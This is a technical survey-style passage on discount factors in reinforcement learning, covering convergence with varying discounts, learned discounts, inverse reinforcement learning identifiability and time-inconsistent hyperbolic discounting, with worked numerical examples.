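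A program that doesn't know where the traps are can start every estimate at zero. With a fixed policy, the estimates in the traps then stay at zero, and Xuan and Wang (2024) prove in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* that the other estimates converge to the true values. The largest error may not shrink at every update, because the discount at accepting states takes time to affect states further away. In their three-state example with γB = 0.99, the largest error stays at 1 for two updates and falls to 0.99 on the third.

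Their general guarantee can be extremely weak. If the smallest transition probability is 0.1 and there are ten non-accepting states outside the traps, it ensures only that the error shrinks by one part in a trillion every eleven updates. This is a worst-case bound, so actual convergence may be much faster.

The proof also doesn't cover an agent that changes its policy as it learns, because a change of policy can create new traps. Suppose the robot is next to the charger and can move to it or wait. With γ = 1, waiting once doesn't lower the value, so both actions have a value of 1. A robot that breaks the tie in favour of waiting will wait forever, even though its values are correct. Hahn and colleagues have the agent choose at random among the best actions, so the robot eventually moves. With γ = 0.9999, waiting is worse by only 0.0001, and errors in the estimates can easily hide that difference.

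### What an agent can be sure of learning

Choosing better discounts can't remove every difficulty. Suppose the robot must choose permanently between two chargers, one perfectly reliable and the other with the one-in-a-million fault. The faulty charger is certain to fail eventually, but if the robot tests it for 100,000 steps, there is about a 90 percent chance that nothing goes wrong. No fixed number of tests is always enough to tell the chargers apart reliably, because the fault could be even rarer.

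Alur and colleagues use a similar pair of environments to prove that, for goals of always staying safe, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of mistakes fixed in advance. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) extends this result to every LTL formula with an infinite horizon and proves that formulas with a finite horizon, such as "reach the charger within 100 steps", can be learned with such a guarantee. Ordinary discounted goals avoid the problem because they give the distant future little weight. With a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the rare fault changes the value by only about 0.01 percent.

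*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes the earlier reward schemes as correct only in an "unreachable limit" of their parameters, but an algorithm can approach such a limit by solving a series of problems, each with a discount closer to one. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that an algorithm of this kind eventually finds an optimal policy for any LTL goal, without knowing the transition probabilities. The algorithm translates the goal into an average reward, then maximizes that average by solving a series of discounted problems.

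The translation needs a reward that depends on a finite memory of the past. If a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, a car that visits once and a car that never visits can spend the rest of time in the same place, so without memory they receive the same average reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average reward, because it suits continuing tasks.

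The two-discount method remains a practical approximation for a designer who can't run an endless series of problems. But γB and γ are settings of the method, not measures of how much anyone cares about the future. If changing them changes the best policy, at least one of them was too low for that environment.

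## Can agents still plan and learn when the discount varies?

With a constant discount below one, an agent can find the values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly to a guess. On each pass, averaging over the next states can't increase the largest error, and the discount then shrinks it. One such pass is called the Bellman operator. An operator that shrinks errors by at least a fixed proportion each time is a contraction, so the Bellman equation has exactly one solution.

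The argument also works for a varying discount that never exceeds some number below one, as *Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out. But most steps of an episodic task have a discount of one, and Pitis allows factors above one. A single pass may then leave the largest error unchanged or increase it, so we have to look at several passes together.

### Multiplying probabilities by discounts

Fix a policy π, and let M be the matrix whose entry for states s and s′ is

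M(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a) γ(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over actions. Each entry is the probability of moving from s to s′, weighted by the discount on the way. The policy's values satisfy V = r + MV, and n passes from a starting guess V₀ give

r + Mr + M²r + … + Mⁿ⁻¹r + MⁿV₀

If the powers of M shrink to zero, the starting guess no longer affects the result and the sum converges to V = (I − M)⁻¹r. The powers shrink to zero exactly when the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. The spectral radius is the rate at which the powers grow or shrink in the long run.

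Suppose there are two states, A with a factor of 1.2 and B with a factor of 0.5, and a coin toss decides which comes next. The rows of M are (0.6, 0.6) and (0.25, 0.25), and its spectral radius is 0.85. If every step earns 1, A is worth 9 and B about 4.33. Starting with guesses that are too high by 1 in both states, the errors are:

| Passes | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
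| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.361 |
| 10 | 0.278 | 0.116 |

The error in A grows at first and falls below its original size only on the third pass. But if we divide the error in A by 1.2 and the error in B by 0.5, the larger of the two results falls by at least 15 percent on every pass. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) states more generally that a non-negative matrix with a spectral radius below one always shrinks the largest error if we weight the states suitably, though equal weights may not work.

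The average factor in this example is also 0.85, but that is a consequence of the coin toss. Suppose the agent instead stays in its present state with some fixed probability. It still spends half its time in each state, so the average factor doesn't change, but the spectral radius does:

| Chance of staying | Spectral radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 |

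With a reward of 1 per step, the values are infinite once the chance of staying in the same state reaches 0.8. Long stays in A multiply the discount of 1.2 by itself many times, and these large products raise the average more than the tiny products from long stays in B lower it.

Of the two slippery cliffs from earlier, the first passes the same test and the second fails it. The agent can never climb back up, so the weight on staying high is an eigenvalue of M. This weight is 0.6 on the first cliff and 1.08 on the second, where the agent trips less often.

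### From horizon continuity to a spectral radius below one

Pitis's Theorem 4 derives the condition from preferences. Let u^π be the list of a policy's utilities, one for each of finitely many states, and consider the plan of following π for n steps and then switching to another policy Ω. Writing out the utility of this plan and subtracting the utility of following π forever cancels the rewards of the first n steps and leaves

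Mⁿ(u^Ω − u^π)

Horizon continuity requires Mⁿ(u^Ω − u^π) to shrink to zero as n grows, for every Ω. If the differences u^Ω − u^π span the whole space, meaning that we can build every vector in it by scaling and adding them, then Mⁿ must also shrink to zero.

Pitis assumes that the utilities span the space and infers that the differences do too, which doesn't always follow. Suppose a finished game stays in its final state forever, with a utility of 10, a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 1. The utility is the same under every policy, so the differences in that state are always zero. Because the factor is 1, the weight on staying there remains 1 in every power of M. Yet the utilities can span the space because 10 isn't zero. We can fix the argument by assuming that the differences span the space. In this example, we can also give the final state a factor of 0 and a reward of 10, since preferences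 don't determine the factor where all policies are equally good.

Pitis calls the matrix (I − M)⁻¹ a generalized successor representation, based on an idea of Peter Dayan's. Each entry is the total discounted weight of visits to one state from a given starting state. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in A has a weight of 5 on A and 4 on B, so A has a value of 9 when every step earns 1.

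### Planning over many policies

An agent searching for the best policy needs the condition to hold for every policy, including bad ones. The earlier example has one state, a safe action with reward 10 and factor 0.5, and a risky action with reward −25 and factor 2. The best policy always takes the safe action and is worth 20. If planning starts from a guess of 24, the guesses fall towards 20. If it starts from 30, the risky action seems to be worth −25 + 2 × 30 = 35, which becomes the next guess. The guess after that is 45, and the guesses keep growing without limit.

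When every policy passes the test and there are finitely many states and actions, one set of weights works for all policies. The weight w(s) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from s if every step earns 1. Whatever the agent does in s, the weighted sum of w over the next states is at most w(s) − 1. If we measure each state's error as a fraction of w(s), every pass therefore reduces the largest fraction by at least 1/W of its size, where W is the largest weight. In the two-state example, the reduction is at least a ninth per pass. Feinberg and Huang's conversion to a constant discount relies on weights of the same kind.

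This result also helps with learning. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* summarizes the standard framework for proving that Q-learning converges. In that framework, a contraction with weighted states is enough, given the usual conditions on noise and step sizes. Q-learning with a separate value for each state and action should therefore still converge when some discount factors exceed one, provided every policy passes the test. Pitis left the analysis of this case to later work.

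### Eventual discounting in economics

Some economists let the factor exceed one to model recessions in which people temporarily value the future more than the present, which pushes interest rates down to zero. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (Stachurski and Zhang, 2019) replaces the usual requirement that the factor be below one with a condition called eventual discounting. It holds if, for some number of periods n, the expected product of the next n factors is below one from every starting state. In the two-state example, the expected products from A over one, two and three periods are 1.2, 1.02 and 0.867, so the condition holds with n = 3.

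Stachurski and Zhang prove that this is equivalent to a spectral radius below one. Under this condition, with bounded rewards and some standard continuity conditions, they recover the main results of the theory: the Bellman equation has a single bounded, continuous solution, an optimal policy exists, and two standard planning methods, value iteration and policy iteration, converge.

In one model, the discount factor rises to 1.02, and the probability of it staying there each period is at most 0.82. The weight on remaining in that state is therefore at most 1.02 × 0.82, or about 0.84, so the condition holds easily. In another model, the factor often exceeds one and the spectral radius is 0.9996, just below the limit of one.

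Whether the condition holds also depends on how long changes in the discount factor persist. Stachurski and Zhang consider a factor that random shocks move around a typical value of about 0.95. If 90 percent of each deviation (on a logarithmic scale) carries over to the next period, the spectral radius is 0.970. If 94 percent carries over and the shocks are the same size, the spectral radius is 1.006 and the condition fails.

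These results assume that the discount factor depends on an outside process, such as the state of the economy, that the decision-maker can't influence. *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) lets the factor depend on each transition of that process, but not on the decision-maker's choices. But the bus manager's factor depends on whether he keeps a worn engine. *Dynamic Programming* covers such cases by letting the factor depend on the state, the action and the next state.

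### When the agent can only approximate the values

In a large task, a program can't store a separate value for each state. It computes the values from features of the states, so changing one value also changes others. After each pass, it has to replace the new values with the closest ones it can compute from the features. This replacement, called a projection, can increase the largest error, but it can't increase the weighted average of the squared errors that it minimizes. White therefore measures errors by such an average, weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there.

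White assumes finitely many states, a policy that keeps returning to all of them, all discounts between zero and one, and at least one transition with a discount below one that the policy sometimes takes. The agent therefore keeps taking that transition, so the spectral radius of M is below one. If each pass also multiplies the error by at most a constant c below one, the final error is at most 1/(1 − c) times the smallest error the features allow.

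For a constant discount γ, c is at most γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ), where λ is the trace parameter from earlier. A higher λ makes the program rely more on actual rewards and less on its own estimates. White computed c for a taxi that drives at random:

| Discounts | c at λ = 0 | 1/(1 − c) | c at λ = 0.9 | 1/(1 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.99 | 0.990 | 100 | 0.908 | 11 |
| Episodic taxi | 0.989 | 91 | 0.903 | 10 |
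| Extra endings near 1% of states | 0.978 | 45 | 0.813 | 5 |
| Extra endings near 10% of states | 0.898 | 10 | 0.468 | 2 |

In the last two rows, every path from the chosen states ends within five steps. Ending the episode at the pickup barely improves the guarantee, probably because a taxi that drives at random seldom picks anyone up. Hard and soft termination give the same c. White's conclusion that λ matters much more than extra terminations holds when endings are rare, but at λ = 0 the extra endings near a tenth of the states improve the guarantee about as much as raising λ to 0.9.

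White states that c is always below one for a constant λ, but this can fail at λ = 0. Suppose an agent in the three-state chain always goes right, so it spends a third of its time in each state. If only the estimate for s₂ is wrong, one pass moves the error to s₁ without shrinking it, because the step from s₁ to s₂ has a discount of one. So c is one and the error bound is infinite, even though the next pass removes the error. For any λ above zero, c is below one.

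White's appendix describes a worse case, in which λ varies and the discount is a constant 0.99. The only two states are equally likely to come next, and λ is 0.9 on entering the first and 0 on entering the second. An error of 1 in the second state alone gives an average squared error of 0.5. Applying the operator once produces an error of about 0.89 in both states, which raises the average squared error to 0.80, so the operator isn't a contraction in this measure. The second state's error spreads because the update gives full weight to the estimate for that state but only one tenth weight to the estimate for the first.

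Emphatic weighting solves this by giving more weight to states whose estimates the program relies on. A state's weight is the time the agent spends there, multiplied by the interest assigned to that state, plus a share of the weight of every state that uses its estimate. Here the second state gets about nine times the weight of the first, so the same pass lowers the average squared error from 0.90 to 0.80. White proves that emphatic weighting always gives a contraction under the conditions above, even if λ varies by transition. Emphatic weighting also fixes the chain by giving the three states weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, which lowers c to about 0.82.

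Neither kind of weighting is enough when factors can exceed one. Suppose a coin toss again decides the next state, and the factor is 1.8 in the first state and 0 in the second. The spectral radius is 0.9, so exact planning works. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero, but the program has only one feature, which makes its estimates 2w and w for some number w.

With λ = 0, the target in the first state is 1.8 × 1.5w = 2.7w, which is 0.7w above the estimate. In the second state, the target is 0, which is w below the estimate. The feature is twice as large in the first state, so the average update to w is proportional to ½(2 × 0.7w − w) = 0.2w. If w starts above zero, it grows without limit. Emphatic weighting changes nothing because it gives both states the same weight.

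The program could learn from complete returns (λ = 1) instead of its own estimates, but these returns can be extremely noisy. If every step in this example earns 1, the returns have infinite variance because the average squared factor is ½ × 1.8² = 1.62, which is above one. So when factors exceed one, a spectral radius below one is enough for exact planning but doesn't guarantee that temporal-difference learning will work with approximate values.

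### Discounts that an agent learns

So far the discount has been part of the task, but a training program can also adjust a discount to make learning easier. Such a discount needn't express anyone's preferences. The predictron, which David Silver and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns an internal model with variable discounts between zero and one. Meta-gradient methods adjust the discount during training according to how well the updated agent does on later experience. They can measure that performance with a separate, fixed discount, so that adjusting the training discount doesn't change the goal.

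A learned discount can go wrong if the program trains it to reduce the temporal-difference error. Suppose the reward is 1 and the estimated values of the current and next states are 95 and 100. A discount of 0.94 makes the error zero, whether or not the estimates are right. Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot with discounts between 0.900 and 0.999. The learned discount became nearly the same in every state, with a mean of 0.911 and a standard deviation of 0.0014.

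Their own method instead chooses γ(s) so that r + γ(s)V(s′) matches a five-step return. The program computes that return with a separate reference discount, so it can't reduce the error just by lowering γ(s). In the same test, γ(s) had a mean of 0.971 and a standard deviation of 0.022.

Adding the method to Soft Actor-Critic raised the average score on Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, from 5,371 with a constant discount of 0.99 to 6,908. A simpler rule, which lowers the discount wherever two value estimates disagree, scored 6,606, achieving about four fifths of that improvement. On the four-legged Ant, the average rose from 3,101 to 4,130, but this is weaker evidence because scores varied widely across the five training runs. Wang and colleagues also tried constant discounts equal to the learned averages, and these did worse than the varying discount.

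In a four-week test on about a million users of the Chinese delivery company JD Logistics, a program using the method chose which coupons to offer. It produced more orders per user than ordinary Soft Actor-Critic, with almost the same spending on coupons.

The variation in the learned discount depends on imperfect value estimates and on how the program collects its data, so the learned discount does not measure what matters in each state. If the value estimates were exact for a constant reference discount, and the data came from the agent's current policy, the five-step return would on average equal r plus that constant times V(s′), and the best fit would be the same constant everywhere. The variation could therefore disappear as learning improves.

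The theory for this method is also limited. Wang and colleagues prove that planning converges for a fixed state-dependent discount below one, with finitely many states and exact calculations. If the discount changes slowly enough during training, the learned values can track it, but the proof assumes that something outside the learning process controls the changes.

Wang and colleagues judged their agents by the rewards they collected and, in the live test, by orders, not by returns computed with the learned discount. When the goal itself has a varying discount, the program may likewise learn with other discounts, but the designer needs to compare the resulting policies using the goal's own discount factors. Otherwise the program could raise its score by discounting a bad future more heavily, without improving that future.

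## Can a discount function be recovered from choices?

In the examples so far, the discount factors were given. In practice, someone has to infer them, either by asking people to choose between lotteries or by watching what people do.

### Measuring one factor

Temporal γ-indifference also works as a measuring procedure. Take a transition t and two continuations, A and B, where the person prefers A, and offer a choice between two lotteries:

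- t·A with probability p, otherwise B
- t·B with probability p, otherwise A

The step t is equally likely in both, so its reward cancels. The utility of the first lottery minus that of the second is

[pγ(t) − (1 − p)] × [u(A) − u(B)]

When p is 1, the first lottery is better for any positive factor, and it gets worse as p falls. At the point where the person is indifferent, the first bracket is zero, so

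γ(t) = (1 − p)/p

If that point is p = 5/9, the factor is (4/9)/(5/9) = 0.8. A factor of one gives p = 1/2, and a factor of two, as with the doubled stake in backgammon, gives p = 1/3.

If A and B are equally good, the second bracket is zero and the person is indifferent at every p, so the measurement needs one to be better than the other. If A is only slightly better, the person may not notice the difference between the lotteries, so a very good continuation and a very bad one work better. Repeating the measurement with another pair checks whether the factor stays the same. If the second pair gives p = 2/3, or a factor of 0.5, the preferences violate the axiom and no single γ(t) fits them.

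Factors close to one are hard to measure this way. Factors of 0.990 and 0.991 have break-even points of about 0.5025 and 0.5023, which are too close for anyone to tell apart, yet the change in factor alters the value of an endless reward by more than a tenth. If the person instead imagines the step happening 100 times in a row, the combined factors are 0.366 and 0.405, and the break-even points are further apart, at 0.73 and 0.71.

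Pitis also suggests asking people about the entries of the generalized successor representation (the total discounted weight of future visits to a state) rather than about single discount factors. A 1 percent error in such an entry changes its contribution to the value by only 1 percent. Pitis adds that these entries don't depend on how we divide time, but this holds only if we measure visits in units of time, because halving the length of a step doubles the number of steps.

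### An algorithm for the whole task

Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers every reward and discount factor from preferences that satisfy their axioms. It uses the empty history, each transition on its own, and each transition twice in a row.

1. Sort these outcomes from worst to best.
2. For each outcome, find the lottery between the best and the worst that is exactly as good.
3. Use the chance of the best outcome in that lottery as the utility, and subtract the empty history's utility from all of them.
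4. Set r(t) = u(t), and calculate γ(t) from u(t) and u(t·t).

The last step follows from the usual formula when the continuation is t itself:

u(t·t) = u(t) + γ(t)u(t), so γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

Here is the result for three steps from the bus example, with factors of 0.9 for keeping a low-mileage engine, 0.5 for keeping a worn one and 0.9 for replacing a worn one:

| Outcome | Chance of the best outcome | Utility |
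|---|---|---|
| Replace a worn engine twice | 0 | −0.333 |
| Replace a worn engine | 0.158 | −0.175 |
| Nothing | 0.333 | 0 |
| Keep a worn engine | 0.404 | 0.070 |
| Keep a worn engine twice | 0.439 | 0.105 |
| Keep a low-mileage engine | 0.684 | 0.351 |
| Keep a low-mileage engine twice | 1 | 0.667 |

The recovered rewards have the right proportions, 1 to 0.2 to −0.5. The discount factor for keeping a worn engine is 0.105/0.070 − 1 = 0.5, and the other two discount factors are 0.9.

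The published algorithm uses the same formula for γ(t) but has two small errors, neither of which affects the theorem. It applies the formula even to the empty history, which gives zero divided by zero. Its search for the break-even lottery also moves in the wrong direction. When an outcome is better than the lottery, the search increases the probability of the worst result. That probability starts at 1, so the next value is 1.5, which is invalid. Ordinary bisection fixes the search.

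A more serious problem is that the formula fails for any transition with u(t) = 0, because u(t·t) is then zero as well. Such transitions are common. In many tasks almost every step has a reward of zero, and so does an accepted double in backgammon. The solution is to follow t with some other continuation h whose utility isn't zero:

γ(t) = (u(t·h) − u(t))/u(h)

The formula is also unreliable when u(t) is small. If the two probabilities for keeping a worn engine are each wrong by 0.01, the calculated factor can range from 0.19 to 0.92. With the direct lottery, an error of 0.01 in p gives a factor between 0.48 and 0.52.

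Some of the questions also concern impossible histories. For example, nobody can replace a worn engine twice in a row, because the new engine has low mileage. The axioms require a preference about this history, but a real manager may have none.

Bowling and colleagues call the algorithm efficient, which is true for a computer, but it requires more answers than any person would give. With 100 observations and four actions, there are 801 outcomes. Sorting them takes nearly 8,000 comparisons, and finding all the break-even points to within 0.001 takes about 8,000 more. A designer would therefore have to assume that most transitions share a discount factor and measure the factor separately for only a few special transitions.

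### What behaviour leaves open

Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer someone's goal from their behaviour. They usually assume a discount and look for a reward. Pitis proposes looking for the reward and the discount function together, but leaves testing whether this helps to later work.

The main obstacle is that behaviour contains too little information. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this problem along with its counterpart in economics. In a model that both fields use, an observer can't see everything that affects a choice, so choices look partly random. The person takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The value of a state is

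V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over actions.

Suppose a bus manager keeps low-mileage engines 90 percent of the time and replaces worn ones 80 percent of the time. Let the reward for each action be the logarithm of its probability, so that keeping a low-mileage engine earns log 0.9 and replacing it earns log 0.1. If every future value is zero, the value at low mileage is V(s) = log(0.9 + 0.1) = 0. The value at high mileage is also zero, so the values are consistent. Because the discount only multiplies zero, these rewards fit the manager's behaviour perfectly with a discount of 0, a discount of 0.9, or one that varies in any way. Rawat and Rust use this reward to show that a perfect fit doesn't mean the reward is right.

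Even with a known discount, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains.

Even if an agent always follows the best plan, its behaviour in a single environment can't show that the discount varies. As we saw with the optimizing process, for every constant discount below one, there are rewards that make the same plan best.

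### What would reveal the discount

One approach is to restrict the rewards. Rawat and Rust report that Abbring and Daljord (2020) could identify a constant discount under certain restrictions, provided people's beliefs about the transition probabilities are correct. For example, suppose two kinds of bus earn the same this year and sell for the same price, but the researcher knows that one will be worth 2 more to the manager next year. If the manager keeps the ordinary kind 50 percent of the time and the better kind 83 percent of the time, the log odds of keeping a bus rise from 0 to 1.6, so the discount is 1.6/2 = 0.8.

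This calculation assumes that both kinds of bus have the same discount. If the discounts may differ, the researcher has to keep the transition fixed and change only what follows it, which usually means changing the environment.

The rockfall on Pitis's cliff is a change of this kind. If an agent on the high path stays there afterwards, we can reject the constant-factor rewards computed before the rockfall. We can't reject every constant discount, because a constant of 0.9 with the repaired rewards fits the behaviour both before and after the rockfall.

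*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that a reward can be recovered up to a constant if the researcher sees optimal policies for it under two different discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments. However, the researcher has to know the discount rates.

Even a record of choices in every possible environment might not determine each discount factor. As we saw when deriving the formula, choices between futures with the same starting state are not enough. Those choices would be the same if the factors for wearing out a low-mileage engine and replacing a worn one were 0.45 and 1.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.9. The choices do determine the product of these two factors, 0.81, because the two steps form a cycle. They also determine the factor of 0.5 for keeping a worn engine, because that step starts and ends in the same state. To determine the first two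 factors separately, we need either comparisons between starting states or an assumption such as equal randomness of choices in every state.

### Assuming the wrong discount

Behaviour gives little information about the discount, so researchers often have to guess it. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study the consequences of such guesses in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They note that estimates of how much people discount vary fairly widely.

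Their explanation uses three places. A person can go straight from the first to the last or make a detour through the middle one. Here are two possible rewards for this person:

| | Straight | Detour, first leg | Detour, second leg | Detour's value at 0.9 | Detour's value at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | 5.46 |
| Reward 2 | 5 | 90 | −94 | 5.4 | 4.46 |

A person with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the detour under both rewards. With a factor of 0.91, the person would still take the detour under the first reward but would go straight under the second. A researcher who wrongly assumes 0.91 sees the same behaviour in both cases and so infers the same reward, which must be wrong in at least one case.

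The second reward comes from adding 0.9x to the first leg and subtracting x from the second, with x = 100. These changes cancel at the true discount of 0.9. At any other discount γ, they change the value of the detour by (0.9 − γ)x, so even a tiny error in γ can reverse the preference if x is large enough.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that in every environment where actions make a difference, any error in the assumed discount means that the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be within any fixed distance below 0.5 of the true one. A weaker guarantee would be worthless, because a reward of zero everywhere is at a distance of 0.5 from any reward that ranks some policies above others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement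 Learning* (2024) explains that such proofs rely on finding two rewards that produce the same behaviour, since the inferred reward must differ from one of them by at least half the distance between them. In the two standard models of partly random choice, a wrong assumption about how random the choices are does not cause this problem.

This worst case depends on large rewards that almost cancel, as in a loan of 90 now and a repayment of 94 later. Many tasks don't have such rewards. If the researcher knows that every reward lies between −10 and 10, x can be at most about 11. An error of 0.01 then changes the value of the detour by at most 0.11, which isn't enough to reverse the choice. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in a similar way, though this helps only if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

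*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that assuming the wrong discount removes any guarantee of inferring the correct optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the problem to discounts that depend on the length of the delay. If two such discounts differ at any delay up to the number of states, there is an environment where for every reward there is another that produces the same behaviour under the first discount but different behaviour under the second.

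These theorems don't cover discounts that vary by transition, but the three-place example does. Only the factor for the first leg of the detour matters there, so one wrong factor is enough to mislead a researcher. Someone who assumes 0.9 everywhere can therefore go wrong at any transition whose true factor is different.

### Comparisons between recordings

Researchers also learn rewards by asking people which of two recordings they prefer, and here too they often treat the discount as known. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compare trajectories of equal length, and the discount is part of the task description. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, and collects people's reasons for their choices. It trains a neural network to predict the reward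 but doesn't learn the discount. According to the paper, comparisons constrain only the order of the clips and don't uniquely determine the reward for each step.

Such comparisons could in principle measure a discount. The 2026 paper uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of preferring one clip to another equal the difference between their scores. Suppose people prefer clip A to clip B 88 percent of the time, but only 83 percent of the time when the same step t is added to the start of both clips. The log odds are 2 and 1.6, and γ(t) is the ratio of the second to the first, 0.8. With 1,000 independent answers to each question, the standard error is about 0.06, which is small enough to distinguish a factor of 0.1 from 0.99, but not 0.95 from 0.99.

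This method can give wrong results if people pay less attention to longer clips. If their answers become more random when t is added, the odds move closer to even, which looks like discounting even when there is none. Break-even lotteries are less affected because they are used to find the point of indifference, without using the amount of randomness. Another option is to compare two different steps of the same length. The loss of attention should then be about the same for both, but this gives only the ratio of their factors.

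## Which preferences need more than a reward and a discount?

A reward and a discount for each transition are enough for preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and memorylessness. Some ordinary preferences violate one of these five conditions. We can repair some of these violations, but not all, by adding information to the state, as in the example with the two rooms and the coloured buttons.

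### Discounts that depend on the delay

So far the discount has depended on what happens, but psychologists and economists more often study discounts that depend on how long someone has to wait. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically, meaning that they weight a reward n days away by 1/(1 + kn) for some positive k.

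Take k = 0.2 and the familiar choice between $100 in 100 days and $110 in 101 days. The values change as the first date approaches:

| Days until the first date | $100 | $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.76 | 5.19 | Wait |
| 10 | 33.3 | 34.4 | Wait |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | Indifferent |
| 0 | 100 | 91.7 | Take $100 |

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, give a general rule for such choices, which is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount shrinks it. Here the reward grows by 10 percent for one extra day. This growth outweighs the discounting for that day when the dates are far off, but not during the last five days, so the person abandons the plan to wait.

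A transition-dependent discount can't cause this reversal. Whatever happens in the first 100 days, the discount factors for those days reduce both amounts by the same proportion, so the choice depends only on the factor for the extra day. If that factor is above 100/110, or about 0.91, $110 is better both in advance and on the day itself.

The factor may still differ from day to day. Someone who is short of cash might have a factor of 0.8 today and expect one of 0.99 on day 100. This person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, plans to wait for the $110 if given the same choice on day 100, and does wait when the day comes. Being impatient now and patient about distant dates is therefore consistent if the person keeps to the plan. Changing the plan violates both dynamic consistency and memorylessness, the latter because putting 100 uneventful days before the two payments reverses the preference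 between them.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which discounts avoid such changes of plan. They let an agent of age k use its own list of weights, where dᵏ(t) is the weight on a reward at time t. They prove that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when each later list is a multiple of the first:

dᵏ(t) = αₖd¹(t) for every t from k onwards

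The choice between two given rewards at different times depends only on the ratio of their weights. If that ratio changes with age, the choice between some pairs of rewards changes too. In the hyperbolic example, the ratio of the weight on day 101 to the weight on day 100 is 0.99 at the start and 0.83 on day 100.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weights depend only on the delay, a constant discount factor is the only one that passes this test. If the weights can also depend on the date, many other discounts pass. For example, an agent could always give a reward at age t the weight 1/t². Its factor for the next step is then 0.25 at age 1, 0.83 at age 10 and 0.98 at age 100, so it becomes more patient without changing its plan. Once the state includes the agent's age, this is an ordinary state-dependent discount. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo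 AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a consistent discount under which the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

Inconsistent discounts can greatly reduce the reward an agent collects. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a single reward, which is worth ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever and earns nothing. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 collects the reward at the third step. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that the loss, judged by the first list of weights, is small if the lists change little in total, so rounding errors do little harm.

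An agent that knows its preferences will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Suppose it can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and let its next self choose either 3 at the second step or 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. The agent currently gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so it values taking the 4 at 8 and the other two outcomes at 5 and 9, respectively. But its next self will give the last two steps weights of 3 and 1 and choose the 3 at the second step, an outcome the agent currently values at only 5. The agent should therefore take the 4.

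A subgame perfect equilibrium is a plan that no single self wants to depart from at its own step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one always exists under mild conditions, but there may be several. In the example with the growing reward, the short-sighted agent has two. It is willing to collect at odd steps in one and at even steps in the other.

Computing an equilibrium can also take exponential time in the worst case. Gan, Hennes and colleagues prove this in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* for agents that apply one constant discount factor to their whole future but change that factor as time passes. If the factor never changes, polynomial time is enough. In one of their examples, an agent can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At the start its factor is 0.95 and it prefers the 110 (a discounted value of 89.6 against 85.7). One step later its factor is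 0.75 and it prefers the 100 (56.3 against 46.4).

When selves at different times disagree about the same choice, adding the date to the state lets a designer build an agent that follows the first self's plan and ignores the others, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### An unknown chance of stopping

Hyperbolic weights can also come from uncertainty about how large a risk is. Suppose a promise of payment is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and an unreliable promise has a 50 percent chance of being broken each day. The chance that the promise survives the first day is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75, so $110 tomorrow is worth $82.50 and $100 now is better. But a promise that has survived five days is about 97 percent likely to be reliable, and its chance of surviving a sixth day is about 0.985, so it is sensible to prefer $110 in six days to $100 in five.

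Fedus and colleagues describe the general version, which Peter Sozou published in 1998. A known constant risk with rate λ acts like a constant discount, giving a weight of e^(−λn) after n days. If the rate is unknown, we average these weights over the possible rates. When the rates have an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is exactly 1/(1 + kn).

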